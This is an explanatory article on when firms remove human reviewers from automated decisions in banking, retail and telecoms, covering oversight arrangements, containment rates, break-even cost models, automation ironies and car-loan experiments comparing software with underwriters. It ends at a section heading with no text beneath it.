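# Removing human judgement from AI-driven business decisions in banking, retail and telecoms

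## What it means to take people out of a business decision

Automated decision-making in business is the use of software to make decisions that employees used to make. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, retailers to set prices, and telecoms operators to choose which customers get a discount for staying. The practice is older than current AI. In about 2019 Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, described computers taking over rules-based loan processing, a job that had occupied tens of thousands of bank employees. Language models, which can read a letter of complaint and write a reply, have since widened the range of cases software can handle. A firm that buys such software still has to choose whether an employee reviews each case before the decision takes effect.

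### One disputed charge, handled three ways

The card network Visa handled 106 million disputes over charges in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to FStech's *Visa rolls out suite of AI-powered dispute resolution tools*. Suppose a customer finds a $180 charge on her debit card from a shop whose name she doesn't recognise, and tells her bank she bought nothing there. The bank's system checks her past payments and the shop's records, finds a delivery to an address on her file, and recommends that the bank reject the claim.

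Under *prior review*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The industry commonly calls this "human in the loop". An employee opens the file before any letter goes out, and may notice that the delivery went to a flat the customer left in the spring.

Under *supervision* ("human on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The system sends the rejection, and an employee monitoring cases on a screen can stop or reverse any of them, so the customer's $180 depends on whether the employee notices her case.

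Under *full automation*, the decision takes effect without anyone looking at the case. The bank may well employ people who test the software and read its monthly totals, but they will learn about the old flat only if she complains.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has similar definitions. The report's example of a human in the loop is the approval of a health insurance claim. Its example of a human on the loop is a chatbot that answers routine questions on its own and alerts staff when it detects frustration in the customer's messages.

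Firms use the labels more loosely than that. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name*, a blog post from a company that sells AI auditing tools, takes a bank's queue of money-laundering alerts and describes four controls that could all go by "human in the loop":

- an analyst approves every alert before it closes;
- an analyst sees only the alerts above a risk threshold;
- a quality team checks a sample afterwards;
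- a manager signs off the whole batch at the end of the period.

Human approval counts as prior review only when it covers every alert. Prove AI proposes that firms state a "coverage ratio", the share of items that a person actually reviewed, and states that no firm is known to report one. Two queues can be described the same way even if one has a ratio of 1.0 and the other 0.04. The ratio also matters for supervision, because at 0.04 about 96 in every 100 customers get decisions that are in effect fully automated, whatever the bank calls them.

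A single dispute can also fall under two arrangements, because the bank and the shop each handle it separately. The shop decides whether to contest the customer's claim, and by August 2026 Findustry AI was offering merchants an AI system for that job. Digital Transactions gave the example of a merchant who lets the system handle disputes under $300 on its own and requires human review above that. With those settings, nobody at the shop would look at a disputed $180 charge, even if the bank reviewed every claim by hand.

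### Escalation, override and containment

*Escalation* means passing a case from the system to a person. The system can escalate a case, for instance when its confidence score is low, and so can a worker or a customer who asks for a person. An *override* occurs when a person replaces the system's decision with their own, as when the bank employee refunds the $180 despite the recommendation to reject.

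*Straight-through processing* means handling a transaction or application from start to finish, including the decision, with no manual step. If a bank's software rejects claims by itself but staff still type the claim forms into it, the bank has fully automated the decision but does not have straight-through processing.

The *containment rate* is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. *Chatbot Containment Rate*, a glossary page from the customer-service AI vendor Fini, gives the example of a chatbot that handles 1,000 conversations, 700 of which end inside the automated channel, for a containment rate of 70%. Fini warns that most vendors count abandoned conversations as contained.

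Suppose the customer disputes the $180 charge through the bank's chatbot. It shows her the record of the charge, she types that the record is wrong, it shows her the same record again, and she closes the window. The bank counts this as a contained contact. If 300 of the 700 contained contacts ended this way, the chatbot solved at most 400 problems in 1,000, but the containment rate is still 70%. The bank could raise the rate further by hiding its telephone number, without solving any more problems.

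Customers have described this loop in complaints about bank chatbots, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reviewed in 2023. The CFPB found that some chatbots could only repeat the information the customer was disputing, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Warns About Risks of Chatbot Use in Consumer Finance* (2023). PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reported that older customers and those whose first language was not English could end up unable to reach a person.

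The size of the gap between contained and solved contacts is much less certain. Parloa, a vendor of customer-service AI, reports that containment averages 70 to 80%, but that 8.9% of chatbot conversations resolved the customer's problem (Reuters, 2026, in what appears to be sponsored content). Parloa has a commercial interest in making older chatbots look bad. Vendors also define containment differently, and Helpfeel's *Containment Rate* counts only contacts that the system fully resolved. Comparing two firms' rates therefore requires knowing how each one counts customers who gave up.

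### Four kinds of system

*Rule-based software* applies conditions that somebody wrote in advance. It suits decisions with a definite test, such as whether a deadline has arrived. Salesforce's *Why Does the 41 Billion Dollar Chargeback Crisis Require a Purpose Built* describes a product that tracks the ten-day limit in Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, and can credit the customer's account provisionally before it expires. Such software does badly with cases its author did not foresee. Many of the chatbots in the CFPB's 2023 review recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words or syntax.

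A *predictive model* uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as a payment being fraudulent or a borrower defaulting. Its output is a number, and a person has to choose the threshold at which that number leads to a refusal. The Financial Stability Board describes banks that use such models to approve or decline credit requests, particularly for cards and car loans. Staff can also make the decision themselves with help from a model. For example, the predictive tool that Visa announced in April 2026 helps bank employees analyse disputes case by case.

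A *language-model assistant* reads and writes text but cannot change an account. It can still do damage through what it tells a customer or shows an employee before a decision. At one regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's report, an assistant extracts figures from small firms' financial documents and drafts the credit proposal. It extracted the figures with a little over 80% accuracy, so a loan officer who does not check them will approve some proposals that contain wrong numbers.

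An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out several steps. Given a complaint about a faulty kettle, it can look up the order, check the returns policy, issue the refund and email the customer. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* asks firms for stronger controls where a system can act in this way "without real-time human approval".

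An AI agent does not have to be given the power to make decisions. Visa and the software company ServiceNow have a dispute service whose agents analyse the customer's history for a human colleague but do not resolve disputes, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*. Companies choose the type of system separately from the level of human review, so they can fully automate a thirty-year-old rule while requiring a person to approve the newest agent's decisions before they take effect.

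### Where the decisions lie in each sector

| Sector | Function | What there is to decide | Systems that can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Credit | Whether to lend, how much and at what rate | Predictive model with rules |
| Banks | Fraud flags | Whether to block a payment or freeze a card | Predictive model with rules |
| Banks | Identity checks | Whether an applicant is who they claim to be | Predictive model that compares faces and documents |
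| Banks | Collections | Whom to contact about a missed payment, and what plan to offer | Rules or predictive model; an agent if it negotiates |
| Shops | Pricing | What price to show, and when to change it | Rules or predictive model |
| Shops | Stock | How much to order for which store | Predictive model |
| Shops | Refunds | Whether to pay, and whether to ask for the goods back | Rules or agent |
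| Shops | Theft detection | Whether to alert staff to a shopper or a till | Predictive model working on camera images |
| Telecoms | Billing | Whether to correct a charge | Rules or agent |
| Telecoms | Retention offers | Who gets a discount for staying, and how large | Predictive model with rules |
| Telecoms | Fault handling | Whether to reset equipment remotely or send an engineer | Rules, predictive model or agent |
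| Telecoms | Network changes | Whether to reroute traffic or alter a setting | Rules, predictive model or agent |

A fraud model's mistake may leave a traveller without a working card for an afternoon, and a mistaken retention offer costs the operator a discount. A faulty network change can cut off many customers before anyone has looked at it.

The Financial Stability Board finds that banks are generally more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions for customers than in operations and risk management. In customer service, staff usually have a role similar to supervising the AI. Dayanand reported in March 2026, in *AI is already deciding your bank calls, flights and bills*, that banks and telecoms providers in the United Arab Emirates let AI handle routine requests, and staff step in only when necessary.

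### What firms save and what they go on paying for

The most obvious saving is wages. Fini uses the 2024 median pay of a US customer service representative, $20.59 an hour, to estimate that a six- to twelve-minute contact costs $2.06 to $4.12 in wages. On 700 contained contacts, a firm would avoid $1,442 to $2,884. If the 300 of these customers who gave up then telephone, the saving falls to between $824 and $1,648, and the firm has also paid for 300 unsuccessful automated conversations.

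Automation also saves time. The regional bank's assistant cut the time needed for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and a chatbot can answer questions overnight without night staff. Software is also more consistent than fifty employees, at least where it follows fixed rules, so the firm spends less on correcting inconsistent decisions. But if a rule is wrong, the software repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers.

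Several costs remain after a company automates a decision. Staff still have to handle exceptions, which tend to be slow because the system has already taken the easy cases. Customers still complain, and a bank must by law respond to a dispute even when a chatbot receives it, as the CFPB reminded firms in 2023. Someone has to test the system before launch and check its decisions afterwards. The company also has to pay licence fees and connect the software to old records.

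A firm that automates a process also has to pay people to practise running it by hand if it wants to keep that skill. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), a survey of financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, lists "collective forgetting" among the risks of AI. This happens when, after enough years of automation, nobody at the firm remembers how to run the process by hand in a crisis that requires it.

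### Removing a worker and removing judgement

A firm can cut staff without removing human judgement from its decisions. One insurer in the Financial Stability Board's report receives about 4,000 emailed requests a month for a preliminary view on a client. Each assessment used to take between one and three days. A system now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. Whether or not this insurer cut staff, a firm in its position could employ fewer underwriters and still have them review each draft before using it.

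A bank can also keep its reviewers but remove their judgement from the decision. If the bank in the $180 dispute kept every reviewer but gave each of them 400 files in an eight-hour shift, they would have 72 seconds per file. Backbase, which sells banking software, says a reviewer of a card dispute should see the evidence on each side, the missing items, the alternative readings of the facts and more. Nobody would weigh all that in 72 seconds, so the reviewers would click "approve" without noticing the old flat.

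Targets can have the same effect as haste. SMU's *Disconnected systems, delay resolution frustrate Singaporean customers* cites Rafael Barros, a lecturer in information systems, who observes that service staff often put internal performance indicators ahead of the customer's problem. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, adds to the pressure. The Financial Stability Board calls the result "rubber-stamping" and advises firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

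A business can also move human judgement from individual cases to the rules that decide them. A large international bank in the same report runs an AI agent that looks for new scam patterns and proposes rules for catching them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though this comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the agent. The bank processes millions of payments a day, far more than the analysts could read, so when a customer's payment trips one of these rules, the decision may be made without anyone considering her case.

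The merchant's $300 limit is likewise one judgement about every future dispute. Prove AI points out that somebody can easily raise such a limit in a settings menu. More cases then go through without anyone reviewing them, although the written description of the control doesn't change and every analyst keeps their job.

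## Theory: when removing the human reviewer saves money

A bank that lets software reject a customer's claim without an employee reading it saves the employee's time, but may have to pay for the mistake if the claim was valid. Whether the bank saves money overall depends on how often the software is wrong, how often the employee would have been wrong, and how much a wrong decision costs. All prices and error rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

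### The break-even loss

Let c_H be the cost of having a person decide one case, and p_H the share of cases the person gets wrong. Let c_A and p_A be the same two figures for the system, and let L be the average loss from one wrong decision. A case then costs c_H + p_H × L on average if a person decides it, and c_A + p_A × L if the system does. When the system is cheaper to run but errs more often, automation costs less in total if

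L < (c_H − c_A) / (p_A − p_H)

Suppose a person costs $6 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong, while the system costs $0.50 a case and gets 5% wrong. Over 100 cases, using the system saves the firm $550 in handling costs but adds three mistakes. The firm gains if a mistake costs less than the break-even loss of $183 ($5.50 divided by 0.03).

The disputed $180 charge falls just below that threshold. If a wrong rejection costs $180, the case costs $9.60 with a human reviewer and $9.50 with the system, so automation saves ten cents. It would save $4.90 on a $20 dispute and lose $9.50 on a $500 dispute.

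A single average loss can mislead because a system can make more than one kind of error. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares people with automation by counting misses and false alarms separately, each with its own cost. In card fraud, a miss is a payment approved on a stolen card, and a false alarm is a legitimate customer's payment being declined.

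The two costs also determine how likely fraud must be before the system should act. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the best threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $190, the bank should block any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud. Of the payments right at that threshold, 19 in 20 are legitimate.

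### When the system makes fewer mistakes

If the system is both cheaper and more accurate than the reviewer, there is no break-even loss. Automation saves money however much a mistake costs, and the saving grows with L. A system that got 1% of cases wrong would save the bank $7.30 on the $180 dispute.

Comparing the error rates of an employee and an automated system assumes that their mistakes are equally expensive. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of software that reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Suppose an employee errs in 2% of cases at $200 a time, and the system errs in 1% at $2,000 a time. Mistakes then add an average of $4 a case for the employee and $20 for the system, bringing their total costs to $10 and $20.50, although the system makes fewer mistakes. Lonkar therefore proposes separate error limits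 for amounts, signs and account numbers, so that a failure in one of them isn't missed when the overall score is good.

Defenders of automation point out that human decisions are expensive and that two loan officers may treat the same file differently. People may also have aims that the firm doesn't share. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, mention a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender. Inconsistency and bias both raise p_H. If the person in the example gets 4% of cases wrong, the break-even loss rises from $183 to $550, and at 5% there is no break-even loss.

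The defenders are right that a firm should not compare its software with a perfect employee, but that doesn't show whether software or people make more errors in a particular job. Experiments on lending have tried to measure this. A predictive model that learns from biased decisions may also repeat the bias in every case it handles, whereas a bank with fifty loan officers probably has some who don't share it.

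### Paying for a reviewer

The bank can also let the system decide first and have a person check its decision. Suppose the check costs c_R and catches a share d of the system's errors. Review pays when

d × p_A × L > c_R

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers catch 60% of those errors and a check costs $4, L must exceed $133 for review to save money. The table compares the three arrangements.

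| Loss from a wrong decision | Person decides alone | System decides alone | System decides, person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $7.00 | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| $180 | $9.60 | $9.50 | $8.10 |
| $500 | $16.00 | $25.50 | $14.50 |

The system and reviewer together get 2% of cases wrong, the same as the person alone, but cost $4.50 to run instead of $6. A bank that never considered review would fully automate the $180 dispute and miss a further saving of $1.40.

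The result depends heavily on d, which researchers have measured in experiments on reviewers. If hurried staff catch only 10% of errors, review doesn't pay until a mistake costs $800. Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of them, the break-even loss rises from $133 to $195. If they overturn slightly more than 3%, they introduce as many errors as they fix, and review never pays. Lonkar accounts for this by counting all the errors that remain after review, and asks firms to record how often reviewers change a correct output.

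A firm with few reviewers has to choose which cases they review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends choosing the cases where the system's confidence is lowest, which maximises the number of correct decisions. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) instead ranks cases by the money a review is likely to save.

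The two rules can select different cases for review. Take a $20 refund with a 45% chance of being wrong and a $5,000 refund with a 3% chance. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, checking the small refund prevents $5.40 of loss on average and checking the large one prevents $90. The first rule selects the small refund because it is more likely to be wrong, while the second selects the large one because checking it prevents more loss. The second rule is therefore better for a firm trying to save money. It also means that each extra reviewer prevents less loss than the last, because the cases most worth checking are assigned first.

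Both rules depend on the system estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If it makes the wrong decision on the $5,000 refund but estimates high confidence, it won't send the case to a human reviewer.

### Harm that others bear

A firm rarely pays for all the harm its mistakes cause. If a bank wrongly rejects a customer's claim, she may give up, and the bank then loses at most her goodwill. A firm that bears only a quarter of the harm will automate until the total harm reaches $733, when its own share is $183.

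Suppose a mistake does $500 of harm in total, of which the firm bears $125. Each case costs the firm $8.50 with a person and $6.75 with the system, so automating saves the firm $1.75 a case, while its customers and others lose an extra $11.25. The firm will not pay for a reviewer until the total harm from a mistake exceeds $533, although review is worth its cost to everyone combined once that harm reaches $133.

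Making the firm compensate customers in full would bring its break-even loss back to $183. Competition can also help, but only if customers realise that the firm has wronged them and can switch to another firm.

Firms can also leave out customers' losses when they calculate whether automation saves money. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out what a bank gains or loses by automating part of its fraud checks. One of the costs is the value of honest payments that the system blocks, multiplied by a "friction" factor. If the system blocks $100,000 of honest payments and the bank sets friction at 5%, the bank counts a cost of $5,000. If it sets friction at zero, it counts no cost, even though the same customers have their payments blocked.

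Automation can shift costs to customers even when it makes no mistakes. In a World Economic Forum (2020) article, the economist Daron Acemoglu describes self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus as "so-so technologies". They cut the firm's costs a little, partly because the customer does the work. If the system in the example also took up $3 worth of each customer's time, the break-even loss for everyone together would fall from $183 to $83, but the firm would still use $183.

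Acemoglu developed the idea with Pascual Restrepo to explain how automation affects employment. Automation displaces workers from the tasks it takes over, but it also lowers costs, which can lead firms to expand and hire elsewhere. Restrepo calls these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. The first can be much larger than the second. On the $180 dispute, the bank removes $6 of paid work to save ten cents, which leaves it almost nothing to spend on lower prices or new staff. On the $20 dispute it saves $4.90, which leaves more room for a productivity effect.

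The evidence for this theory comes from whole industries. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Restrepo's survey of the research finds wide qualitative support for displacement. Neither result shows that a particular bank's automation is "so-so", since that depends on how much the bank saves per case. But the theory weakens the claim that automation must be good for the economy if it is profitable for a firm.

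### One fault, thousands of wrong decisions

The break-even rule treats mistakes as if they happened one at a time. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault, such as a wrong exchange rate, produces many wrong decisions, within a firm or across firms. The loss is

decisions per hour × hours to detection × share affected × L

Suppose a system makes 600 decisions an hour, a fault makes 20% of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs $50. The fault then costs the firm $6,000 an hour. If it starts on Friday evening and staff find it 48 hours later, the firm has made 5,760 wrong decisions and lost $288,000. If they find it in two hours, the loss is $12,000.

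Such a weekend would barely change the yearly average. If the system runs all year, 5,760 extra mistakes raise its error rate by about 0.1 percentage points and cost five or six cents a decision. On those figures, one such weekend a year would not cancel a saving of $5.50 a decision. The danger is greater if L rises when many mistakes happen together, for example because thousands of customers call at once and nobody can answer them. A small firm may also be unable to survive losing in one weekend what it could have absorbed over a year.

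Reviewing a small sample of decisions can reveal a fault much sooner. Suppose staff check five random decisions an hour at $4 each and recognise 60% of the wrong ones. They then have a 92% chance of spotting at least one affected case within four hours, when the loss stands at $24,000. If that leads them to the fault, the firm avoids $264,000 of the 48-hour loss. The checks cost about $175,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves if the firm had one such fault a year. They would rarely catch a one-off error affecting a single customer, because staff would review fewer than 1% of decisions.

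The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and each step follows the last so quickly that people have no time to intervene. He called this second property *tight coupling*. A shop's systems are tightly coupled if a wrong price leads at once to an accepted order, a card payment and a parcel on a lorry.

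On this view, a firm can reduce its losses by waiting before it carries out the system's decisions. Suppose the system approves refunds and the firm waits 24 hours before paying them. If staff take 48 hours to find a fault, they can still cancel the second day's refunds, which cuts the loss from $288,000 to $144,000. If they find it within 24 hours, the firm has not yet paid any of the faulty refunds. However, every customer with a valid refund also waits an extra day.

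Perrow's theory is hard to use for deciding how much delay to build in, because it gives a shop no scale for measuring how tightly coupled its systems are. A firm that has never had a serious accident also can't use the theory to tell whether its systems are safe or it has been lucky.

### Which cases still need a person

Somebody has to work out what L is, and *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) calls that work "judgement". *Prediction* is estimating the facts, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. *Judgement* is determining what each possible action is worth given those facts, which here means how much the bank loses by refusing an honest customer and how much it loses by paying a thief. If the bank were certain that a payment was fraudulent, it would refuse it without needing either figure. It needs both when it has only a 5% suspicion, which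 is why somebody had to supply the $10 and the $190 in the fraud example.

A firm can automate a decision once it has written the necessary judgements into the software. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take the most common cases, because firms have had reason to work out the best action for each. They expect machines to take the rarest cases too, because nobody knows how to improve on a default action there and software can apply a default as well as a person can. People would keep the cases in between. As prediction improves, more cases become clear enough for human judgement to be worth the effort. Better AI could therefore increase the demand for people, at least until the firm studies their decisions and programs those too.

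The model's weak point is the default, a "safe" action whose value the firm already knows. If a bank's default in an unusual dispute is to reject the claim, that is safe for the bank, but the customer bears the loss. A bank following the theory would then give the least human attention to the customers with the most unusual problems.

The model also assumes that only people can do the judging, which was easier to accept in 2019. A language model can now estimate the cost of losing a customer, and if such estimates are good enough, fewer of the cases in between will need a person. The firm would still have to decide whether to use the estimates.

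*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper by Agrawal and colleagues, finds that people will hand some decisions to machines even though human input would improve them. The break-even rule has the same implication, because below $183 the firm knowingly accepts three more mistakes in every hundred cases.

### How authority changes effort

The formula for review treats d as fixed, but Athey and colleagues argue that how hard people work depends on who has the final say. In their model, a firm wants the best of several options, and both an AI and an employee search for it. If its search succeeds, the AI picks the best option for the firm. The employee prefers a slightly different option and has to spend effort to find it.

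Suppose the best option is worth $100 to the firm, the employee's favourite is worth $90, and the AI finds the best option 60% of the time. Suppose also that the employee gets half as much personal benefit from the AI's choice as from their own.

If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only in the 40% of cases where the AI fails. The employee therefore makes less effort, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel", and succeeds 40% of the time under the paper's simplest assumption about effort cost. If the employee has authority, effort always brings some benefit, and the success rate rises to 70%. The firm earns $74.40 on average when the AI decides and $81 when the employee decides with the AI as a backup.

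In the model, a better AI makes people try less, so a firm may do better with an AI that is less reliable than it could be. In the same example, a firm with no AI would earn $90, and an AI with authority would have to succeed 89% of the time to match that. Once an AI is nearly perfect, the firm should let it decide.

These figures overstate how well employees perform. Under the model's simplest assumption about the burden of effort, an employee without AI finds the answer every time, which no real employee does. The model also leaves out wages, the main saving in the break-even rule. A more reliable conclusion from the model is that a firm that measures how many errors staff catch under one arrangement can't assume the number will hold after it gives the system more authority.

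### Skills that fade

People can also lose the ability to step in, even when they try. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of automated plants seldom practise the skills they need in an emergency, which demands more skill than normal running because something has already gone wrong. Early automated plants could rely on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have the same knowledge. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training operators, because they rarely get to practise.

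The cost of keeping a trained team belongs in c_A. If it adds $0.40 to each automated decision, the break-even loss falls from $183 to $170. The effect is small at high volumes, but a firm that omits training from this calculation will probably also fail to budget for it.

Bainbridge was equally doubtful about supervision. She cited research showing that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a screen for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring people to log the readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing them. Review therefore becomes less worthwhile as a system improves, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and bored reviewers now catch 30% of errors instead of 60%. The loss per error above which review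 saves money rises from $133 to $1,333.

Automation can also delay detection by compensating for a fault until it is too large to control. A stock system with a broken sales feed might keep ordering to cover shortages that don't exist, and staff would see full shelves and not notice the fault until the warehouse overflowed.

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, where operators may have minutes or less to act. She noted that automatic shutdown is the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap. The argument about lost skill is stronger for network changes than for refunds, because a bank can freeze its refunds for an afternoon while staff work out what happened, but a telecoms operator can't switch off its network while engineers relearn how to run it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and found that technology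 had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies she described remained.

### Error rates, losses and detection times

None of these theories supplies the numbers needed to decide whether to remove the reviewer, and small errors in those numbers can change the answer. Suppose a bank tests its system on 200 old disputes and finds ten wrong decisions, an error rate of 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%. The break-even loss would be $1,100 at the low end and $79 at the high end, so the bank can't tell from this test whether to automate the $180 dispute.

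Showing that errors are very rare takes far more cases. Lonkar calculates that a firm would need about 2,995 cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 invoices from one supplier, all with the same layout, would give much weaker evidence.

The loss from a mistake is harder to observe, because a customer who leaves the bank after a wrong rejection may never say why. A firm can calculate its average detection time only from the faults that somebody found, so the average leaves out a fault that has been running unnoticed for a year.

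## Experiments on loans, prices and stock

A firm can't tell whether its software or its staff make fewer mistakes by comparing their records, because it usually gives them different cases. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how US car lenders divide the work. Software approves applicants with clean credit histories and rejects the riskiest. A credit analyst gets the applications in between and those with missing or inconsistent details, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. The analyst's loans may well default more often even if she is the better judge.

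Khoei's data show how misleading the raw figures can be. Of the new-car loans made before the pandemic, 2.2% defaulted within 36 months at lenders that used only software, compared with 8.3% at lenders that used both software and people. But borrowers at the software-only lenders had an average credit score of 757, against 735 at the others, so they would probably have defaulted less often however their loans were approved.

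Random assignment solves this problem. If a lender flips a coin to decide whether software or an underwriter handles each of thousands of applications, both will receive much the same mix of easy and hard cases. Any large difference in results must then come from who made the decision.

### Two million car-loan applications

After one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013, it randomly assigned each loan application, with equal probability, to the software or to an underwriter. The software decided its applications with no person involved. The lender assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and made about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*.

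The underwriters' loans had an average profitability of 26.4%. The software's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable, a relative gain of 10.2%, and its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative drop of 6.8%.

The software's advantage was largest on difficult loans. Its loans were 4.1 points more profitable among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The version of *Rise of the Machines* published in *Management Science* describes the software and the underwriters as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply, while the software's stayed fairly steady. Lenders that send their difficult cases to people may therefore be dividing the work the wrong way round, at least when the economy is stable.

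Incentives explain part of the gap. A car dealer typically sends each application to several lenders, so an underwriter has to offer attractive terms to win the loan. At this lender, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more to lend a high-risk borrower over 125% of the car's value, which is $25,000 on a $20,000 car. The underwriter could still offer such a borrower a competitive rate on a loan just below that limit.

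Underwriters seem to have used that freedom. Just below the line, they lent to borrowers with lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the software did, and they charged lower interest. After 36 months, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' loans and were 7.5 points more profitable. This fits the argument of Athey and colleagues that employees may have aims the firm doesn't share. It also means that some of the software's advantage came from having no incentive to win the loan, rather than from predicting defaults. The lender might have gained some of the same benefit by changing what it rewarded underwriters for, but the experiment didn't test that.

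The study also did not test having a person review the software's decisions, which was the cheapest arrangement for the $180 dispute in the worked example. Jansen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) in which human discretion improved somewhat on a lending model's recommendations.

Some of the extra profit was a transfer from borrowers to the lender. The software's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, or 0.29 points after Jansen and colleagues adjusted for differences in the borrowers, cars and loans. On a $20,000 debt, 0.44 points is about $88 a year.

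### Car loans during the pandemic

The trial measured lending in a stable economy. Khoei studied lending when COVID-19 made past loans a poor guide to new ones. No lender in the data assigned applications at random, so Khoei looked for a feature of the lenders' settings that had nearly the same effect.

At Nissan's finance company, the chance that software would approve a loan without an analyst jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and by 24 at 700. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are about equally likely to repay, but the one with 721 is more likely to have had a loan approved by software alone. Comparing people just above and just below such a cutoff is called a *regression discontinuity* design. It works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff, and Khoei found no jump there in borrowers' incomes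 or in the share with a co-borrower.

Crossing the line changes the decision-maker for only some loans, so the difference in default rates has to be divided by the share of loans that switch. If crossing it raises the chance of automated approval by 5.6 percentage points and the default rate by 0.8 points, then moving a decision from a person to software raises the default rate on those loans by about 14 points (0.8 divided by 0.056).

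Khoei then compared this effect before and after the pandemic began, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If software had always been slightly worse for these borrowers, subtracting the earlier gap from the later one would remove that constant difference and leave only the change. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the pandemic. To support this assumption, Khoei shows that default rates for the two kinds of loan had moved in parallel before the pandemic.

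Before COVID-19, there was no significant difference between the software's loans and the analysts'. This is consistent with Jansen and colleagues, who found the smallest gap among borrowers with good credit scores. After the pandemic began, automated loans became 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within 24 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36 months, relative to loans approved by people. The 12-month estimate of 3.6 points is statistically weaker.

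Khoei's explanation is that the analysts adapted to the pandemic while the software couldn't. Payment holidays and government support had pushed up credit scores, so a score of 720 no longer indicated the same risk as in 2019. Lenders couldn't retrain their models until enough pandemic-era borrowers had repaid or defaulted. The data show that the analysts meanwhile made smaller loans over shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they also discounted the inflated scores and expected layoffs in the industries worst hit, but this is an inference because the data don't record their reasoning. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, and Khoei accepts that this may have caused some of the extra defaults.

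*When Models Fail* is a working paper, and its main estimates apply only to borrowers near three credit scores at two carmakers' finance companies. The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The sample of 179,968 loans is large, but the scaling magnifies any error. The 14.3-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.5 to 26 points, and the average 36-month default rate in the sample was only 2.7%. The same method implies that automated loans grew by 57 percentage points relative to the car's value, compared with loans approved by people, which is hard to believe.

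A broader comparison in the same paper gives more plausible numbers, using about 4.5 million loans from lenders that used only software and lenders that used both software and people. During the pandemic, Khoei found, 36-month defaults rose by 2.6 points more at the software-only lenders. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. Borrowers with low scores were also the group where software had its biggest advantage in the experiment by Jansen and colleagues. Khoei's comparison is weaker evidence of causation, because the lenders chose how much to automate and may differ in other ways.

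Lenders that still had analysts could have sent them more applications, but Khoei estimates that they shifted only 2.6% of their loans to manual review, and attributes this to a shortage of underwriters. Existing staff had little spare time, and new staff need long training before their judgement is reliable. Lenders that used only software had no analysts to turn to. The shift to manual review didn't happen everywhere. Khoei's sample figures imply that the automated share near the thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen rose from about 28% to about 41%.

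The gap in defaults later narrowed, which Khoei takes as a sign that lenders had updated their models with data from the pandemic.

### Model risk and the lenders that stopped lending

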